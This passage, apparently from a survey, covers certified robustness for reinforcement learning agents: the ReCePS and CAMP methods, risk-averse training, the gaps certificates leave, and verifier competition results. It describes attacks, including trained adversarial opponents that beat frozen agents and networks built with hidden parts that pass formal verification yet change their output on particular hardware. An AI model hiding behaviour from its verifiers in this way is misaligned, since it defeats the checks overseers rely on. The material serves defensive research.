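Here J is the return of an episode without an attack, ε_D is the limit on the divergence, and f\* is a function determined by the choice of divergence. Any values of ν and η give a valid lower bound, and the search only makes that bound as high as possible. ReCePS can therefore choose ν and η with a small sample of episodes, then use a large new sample to estimate the average and its confidence limit.

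Splitting the return into targets loses no information if the method uses every target and the exact share of noisy runs that reach each one. The worst case for every target can occur in the same environment, one where the return falls steadily as a single coordinate of the first noisy observation rises. No valid method that uses only the noisy returns can then guarantee a higher bound. Mu and colleagues argue that the splitting does lose information, and they report higher bounds for their method, ReCePS, than for the method of Kumar and colleagues. That advantage must come from how ReCePS handles sampling error, or from the earlier method using too few targets.

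Mu and colleagues also object that CROP covers only attackers who don't adapt. Kumar and colleagues' theorem resolves this objection for the bound on average return, because it covers adaptive attackers and its bound is never lower than the one from CROP's formula.

ReCePS can certify against other kinds of attack, including one that replaces the agent's action at a limited number of steps. It can also certify against attacks with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all absolute changes. Li and colleagues, whose method extends ReCePS, use total variation with Gaussian noise for the ℓ1 certificate. With a win rate of 0.95 and ε = σ, this certificate guarantees a win rate of 0.57 under attack. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 0.74 against the same attacks, because the ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is never smaller than its ℓ2 norm.

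Both ReCePS and its extension simplify the calculation by assuming that the attacker uses its entire budget on the first step. For Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget, this assumption does not invalidate the certificate. By the theorem, an adaptive attacker can lower the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, which equals the total variation distance for an attack on the first step alone.

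### Training for a larger certificate

Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with the same noise the agents would face later, but added no loss term to improve the certificate. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) introduced such a term for DQN in *CAMP in the Odyssey*. CAMP stands for Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy.

The certified budget for an episode comes out of a search over sampled returns, which gives the optimizer no gradient to follow. CAMP therefore works on single decisions. It uses a radius of the same form as CROP's, which grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values, and adds the loss

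L_rob = λ · max{ 0, η − [Q(s̃, a₁) − Q(s̃, a₂)] }

where s̃ is a noisy observation, a₁ and a₂ are the two actions the network rates highest, and λ is a weight. The target gap η is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the training batch. If the two best actions have Q-values of 8 and 6 and the batch ranges from 0 to 10, the loss is 8λ. Since two Q-values in the batch can't differ by more than η, the loss almost always pushes the gap wider. Like SA-DQN's penalty, it takes no account of whether the second action is nearly as good as the first.

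Adding this loss directly to the DQN loss made the network overestimate Q-values. Raising the highest Q-value to widen the gap also raises DQN's training targets. CAMP avoids this with two networks, as RS-DQN did. A reference network learns from noisy observations with the ordinary DQN loss. The policy's own network learns from L_rob and from an imitation loss, the cross-entropy between the two networks' action preferences:

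L_im = −Σₐ P_ref(a | s̃) ln P(a | s̃)

A softmax converts each network's Q-values into these probabilities. The imitation term keeps the policy's actions sensible while L_rob separates them. L_rob applies only where the reference network also scores a₁ at least as high as a₂. On Atari, Wang and colleagues trained the reference network first, then trained a copy of it for another million steps.

Widening the gap at each step is a heuristic for robustness over a whole episode, because it doesn't give a known bound on return. The certificate doesn't depend on this heuristic, since it is computed after training from 10,000 noisy episodes using the theorem of Kumar and colleagues.

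Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with agents trained with noise alone, and with NoisyNet, which randomizes the network's weights. The largest improvement was on CartPole with five-frame observations and σ = 0.4, where CAMP doubled the certified return for total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also clearly did better on a simulated motorway. The gains on Atari were smaller, and on Pong they were most noticeable for budgets between about 0.04 and 0.25. Training with CAMP took roughly twice as long on most tasks, for example 28 hours instead of 13 on Pong.

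These comparisons leave out the most likely competitors, SA-DQN and RADIAL, which also separate actions. Wang and colleagues didn't train either agent with noise and certify it in the same way. The results show that a loss on the gap helps a smoothed policy, but not that this loss is better than the older ones.

Their evidence on why CAMP helps is also weak. They recorded the smallest gap between the top two Q-values over 10,000 CartPole games and found that CAMP raised it from zero. But the largest value in their results was about 0.0002, and most were far smaller. A gap that small gives a radius of practically zero, so it can't explain a doubled return. The average gap, or the gap at the steps where a mistake loses the game, would be more informative.

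### Risk-averse training

Li and colleagues took a different route in September 2026. They didn't add a robustness loss, but changed what the agent tries to maximize, from the expected return to the exponential utility

(1/β) ln E[exp(βJ)]

where J is the return. When β is close to zero this is almost the expected return. When β is negative, low returns count for more than high ones. Suppose one policy always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 12 with equal probability. The second has the higher average, 6, but at β = −0.3 its utility is only 2.2, so a risk-averse agent prefers the first.

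They also certify this utility by substituting it for the return in ReCePS's calculation. The β used in training can differ from the one in the certificate, so they could train agents at several levels of risk aversion and compare the agents' certified bounds at the same β.

On Lunar Lander, risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary expected return. The bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They also rose and then fell on CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. In the maintenance problem, the agent decides when to repair a machine that slowly wears out. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine is in its worst condition. Risk-averse agents repair earlier, which leaves them a margin when an attacker makes the machine look healthier than it is. Very risk-averse agents repair so early that the extra cost outweighs the protection.

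The advantage was greatest at large budgets, possibly because the certified bound there depends almost entirely on the worst episodes, which risk-averse training improves. On Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.05 and the total budget went up to 1, or 20σ. At 6σ, the total variation limit already lets an attacker move 99.7% of the probability from good episodes to bad ones. At such budgets, the certificate gives little information about how the agent responds to a perturbed observation.

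Li and colleagues were not the first to try to improve the certificates of reinforcement learning policies instead of only computing them, although they say that, to their knowledge, they were. Wang and colleagues presented CAMP, which aims to raise certified expected returns, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, more than a year earlier, and Li and colleagues don't cite it. CAROL had also trained agents to raise a certified return, though through a learned model. Li and colleagues may well be the first to use risk aversion for this purpose. They compared risk-averse training only with risk-neutral training, so it isn't known whether it raises certified returns more than CAMP does, or whether combining the two would work better.

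## What a certificate leaves unproved

An action certificate guarantees only that an attacker can't change the policy's action, whether that action is good or terrible. A policy that always moves the joystick up, whatever appears on the screen, has an action certificate at every state and for every perturbation budget, but it may lose every game.

The RADIAL agents that collapsed when the margin in their loss was too large came close to ignoring their observations. Any loss that penalizes changes in the action encourages this to some degree, because a network can reduce the loss by responding less to what it observes.

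Most researchers report nominal return beside the ACR, which can reveal a useless policy with a high ACR. A high certified return rules out such a policy by itself, but only if the reward measures what people care about.

### What the reward leaves out

In the CARRL navigation task, the agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. If a verifier proves that the expected undiscounted return is at least 0.75 under any allowed attack, the policy might reach the goal in 80% of runs and collide in the other 20%, or it might reach the goal in 75% and stop safely in the rest. Both policies have an expected return of 0.75, but most people would much prefer the second.

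One answer is to certify the absence of collisions directly, as Wu and colleagues did for driving. This requires defining exactly what counts as safe, which can be difficult too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks in an annual contest between verification programs. In one task, an object detector passes if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one of its boxes still identifies the original object. An attack that made the detector report a second, imaginary pedestrian would not violate this property, though it could make a car brake hard on a motorway.

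### States nobody checked

A certificate computed at a recorded state covers only observations near that state. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" for this reason. They also warn that such terms can sound very convincing to non-experts, and that relying too much on robust training without understanding its limits could harm society.

An agent can partly avoid the problem by running the verifier as it acts. CARRL's fast bounds took under two milliseconds per decision, so this is practical for small networks. But if the proof fails at some step, the agent needs a safe alternative, such as stopping, which a ground robot may be able to do but an aircraft can't.

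Another option is to prove a property for every state in advance. The Lyapunov certificates do this within a region, and a task called cersyve in the 2026 contest requires it for an entire bounded state space. In cersyve, a network marks out a set of states that should be safe. The verifier must prove that no state in the set breaks the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system out of the set. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The systems had two to six coordinates, so these results don't suggest that such proofs are possible for an agent that sees pixels.

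### Changes outside the budget

Many ordinary changes in an image exceed the budgets used in these experiments. If the light gets 10% brighter, a mid-grey pixel changes by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost 13 times a budget of 1/255. A speck of dirt that turns one white pixel black changes it by 255 times that budget. The certificate doesn't cover either change, though neither would necessarily confuse the agent.

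Changes to the environment itself are a different problem. If a robot's joint wears out, its observations may still be accurate and its action certificates still valid, but the same torque now moves the leg less. A return certified for the old joint no longer applies, for the same reason that model error weakened the earlier proofs. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such changes.

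For changes such as lighting, a verifier can replace the pixel budget with a description of the change. It adds a layer in front of the network that turns a brightness setting into pixel values, then bounds the output over a range of settings. Suppose two pixels both have brightness 0.5, the network outputs their difference, and the light may vary by 10%. If the verifier treats the pixels separately, each lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so it can only bound the difference between −0.1 and 0.1. With the added layer, one setting controls both pixels, and the verifier can prove that the difference is always 0. Such certificates, often called semantic, can therefore cover much larger changes to each pixel.

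In MetaRoom, one of several examples in the 2026 contest, the verifier has to show that a network still recognizes an indoor object after the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The contest version also gives each pixel its own range. This makes the task harder because the ranges include many images that no camera movement could produce, as in the example with two pixels.

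In another task, a network learns to slant images of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks a classifier on every image this network can generate within a limited range. A third task uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. An image-generating network replaces the camera and generates each view using the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then check the controller's output over a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values.

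These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. If it never produces puddles, a proof about all its images does not apply to a wet taxiway. The certificate covers a more realistic kind of change than a pixel budget does, but someone still has to show that the generator's images include the ones the real camera will record.

### An opponent who changes the true state

An attacker may also have no access to the agent's observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied this case in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using games between two simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block the runner. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

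The researchers froze agents that others had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They then used PPO to train an opponent against each frozen agent, or victim, for 20 million steps. The opponent could only move its own body. It could not see the victim's weights or directly alter the victim's observations.

In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent lay contorted on the ground without ever standing up and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it, though this worked less well against two other victims.

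Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain these results. To test whether the opponent won by influencing what the victim saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's real position in the victim's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the runner lost You Shall Not Pass with and without this change.

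| Runner | Lost to a normal blocker | Lost to the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Doesn't see its opponent | 78% | at most 1% |

The runner's observations were accurate throughout, so this attack works even when ε = 0. Even if every state in the game had a valid action certificate for some small budget, the runner would still take the same bad actions when it saw its opponent on the ground.

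The runner that can't see its opponent also shows that a policy can be stable without being competent. Its actions don't depend on the opponent's observed position, so it has a perfect certificate against changes to that observation. Not seeing the opponent helps it against the trained opponent but makes it much worse against a normal one.

A certificate could cover the opponent if the verifier treated the opponent's moves as part of the environment and checked every move it might make. Gleave and colleagues argue that such formal methods are practical only in simple environments where the attacker controls few variables. Retraining the victim against the trained opponent did protect it from that opponent, but when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically getting in its way. They suggest that repeated retraining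 might protect against a range of opponents, but it would give no guarantee against the next one.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Even within the budget, a proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs. Verification usually treats the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that this difference can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

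For example, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using single precision, a common format in machine learning, gets 0 because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Suppose a network multiplies this result by 10 to get the Q-value of braking, and the Q-value of accelerating is 5. With exact arithmetic the agent would brake, with a margin of 5, but on the computer it accelerates because the Q-value of braking comes out as 0.

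The order of floating-point operations can also change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between machines or even between runs. A proof in exact arithmetic doesn't account for these differences, because the deployed network uses floating point.

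Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden parts that detect the numerical precision or the order of operations and change the output when they find a particular combination. All the verifiers they tested gave bounds that failed to contain the deployed networks' output. A supplier could therefore get a network certified and still control how it behaves on the customer's hardware.

An honestly trained network is much less exposed to rounding errors, which are usually tiny compared with a margin of, say, 0.2 between two Q-values. Requiring a minimum margin therefore removes most accidental failures. For stronger protection, the verifier can model the rounding of the actual hardware, though Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation. Running the network in fixed-point arithmetic also makes it possible to limit the rounding error.

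The verifier can also contain ordinary programming errors. In the main track of the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, while another leading program had 94. These counts include faulty counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they don't show how often a program certified something untrue. The organizers want programs to eventually output proofs that other software can check, so users would not have to trust the verifier itself.

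### How large a network can be

The contest is also the best recent evidence of what verifiers can handle. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 30 sets, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five of the sets.

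| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe sets for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classification, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

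The collision-avoidance networks are the closest to the policies considered here, since each chooses a turn instruction from the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input range into small pieces. The image classifiers are smaller, but each has 3,072 inputs, and one in five problems remained unsettled. Its designers also deliberately made that set difficult by removing the images that a basic method could certify.

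A larger network can also be harder to certify, even after training on guaranteed bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with MTL-IBP for a perturbation budget of 2/255. The standard one reaches 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy, both higher than any result in the earlier comparison of training methods. A wider version reaches 85.4% clean accuracy but only 60.3% certified accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the test images for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one. Some of the lost certified accuracy may therefore come from the verifier rather than the network.

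Large language models are much further from this range, typically with billions of parameters. They use the transformer architecture, and the contest's transformer image classifiers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The designers had to shrink and simplify these classifiers to make verification possible.

The contest includes a text task called safeNLP. Its networks recognize, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies them. To define the allowed changes, the designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted all the versions into numbers and took the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then checks every point in the box.

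The certificate covers the small classifier but not the language model in front of it. A new rewording may fall outside the certified box, and the box may contain points that match no sentence. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen what users send to a larger system, but the certificate would not limit what that system does with a message that passes.

None of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves certifying an agent built on a large language model, though they cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on ZonoGPT, which is intended as a step towards verifying large GPT models. The contest covers only what its participants propose, so someone may have certified such an agent outside it, but the transformers in its standard tests are still small.

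### Whether the proofs are worth having

The case for certificates starts with earlier defences that stronger attacks later broke. Kaulen and colleagues want formal guarantees because attacks can miss harmful perturbations. A valid proof rules out successful attacks within its perturbation budget, including attacks not yet developed.

Everett (2021), one of CARRL's developers, argues in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that self-driving cars, passenger aircraft and surgical robots need safety guarantees, and that a robot sent to another planet needs assurance because nobody can repeat the mission if it fails. Engineers in these fields often have good equations for the machine they control, which makes reachability analysis possible.

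Regulators may also demand this kind of evidence. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the task on aircraft parts, says that authorities will not approve new machine-learning products for safety-critical aircraft functions without rigorous verification. The task's properties are a good answer to the complaint that verifiers can only prove that small changes don't matter. Some require the predicted remaining life to move in the right direction as the sensor readings change, and others require it to stay within a sensible range under given conditions.

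Gleave and colleagues emphasize environments that contain other agents. They argue that a real attacker usually can't edit an agent's observations, so a budget on such edits describes the wrong threat. They cite earlier work in which Gilmer and co-workers make a similar point about images, and Uesato and co-workers regard norm budgets as only a convenient local approximation of the real worst case. Gleave and colleagues propose testing agents in complex settings against trained opponents. They acknowledge that this provides no formal guarantee, and they don't claim that certificates are useless.

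The two positions are largely compatible. A certificate can rule out the threat of a false sensor reading on a well-understood machine, but current certificates don't cover an opponent lying on the ground. The harder disagreement is over how far proofs can extend into open environments. Everett is cautious here too, and lists high-dimensional systems, computing time, loose bounds and realistic sensors such as cameras as open problems.

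He also observed in 2021 that researchers rarely made verification part of training. That has changed. Set-based reinforcement learning and CT-BaB both train on the kind of bounds the later proof needs. The limit on how many variables a proof can handle remains a much larger obstacle.
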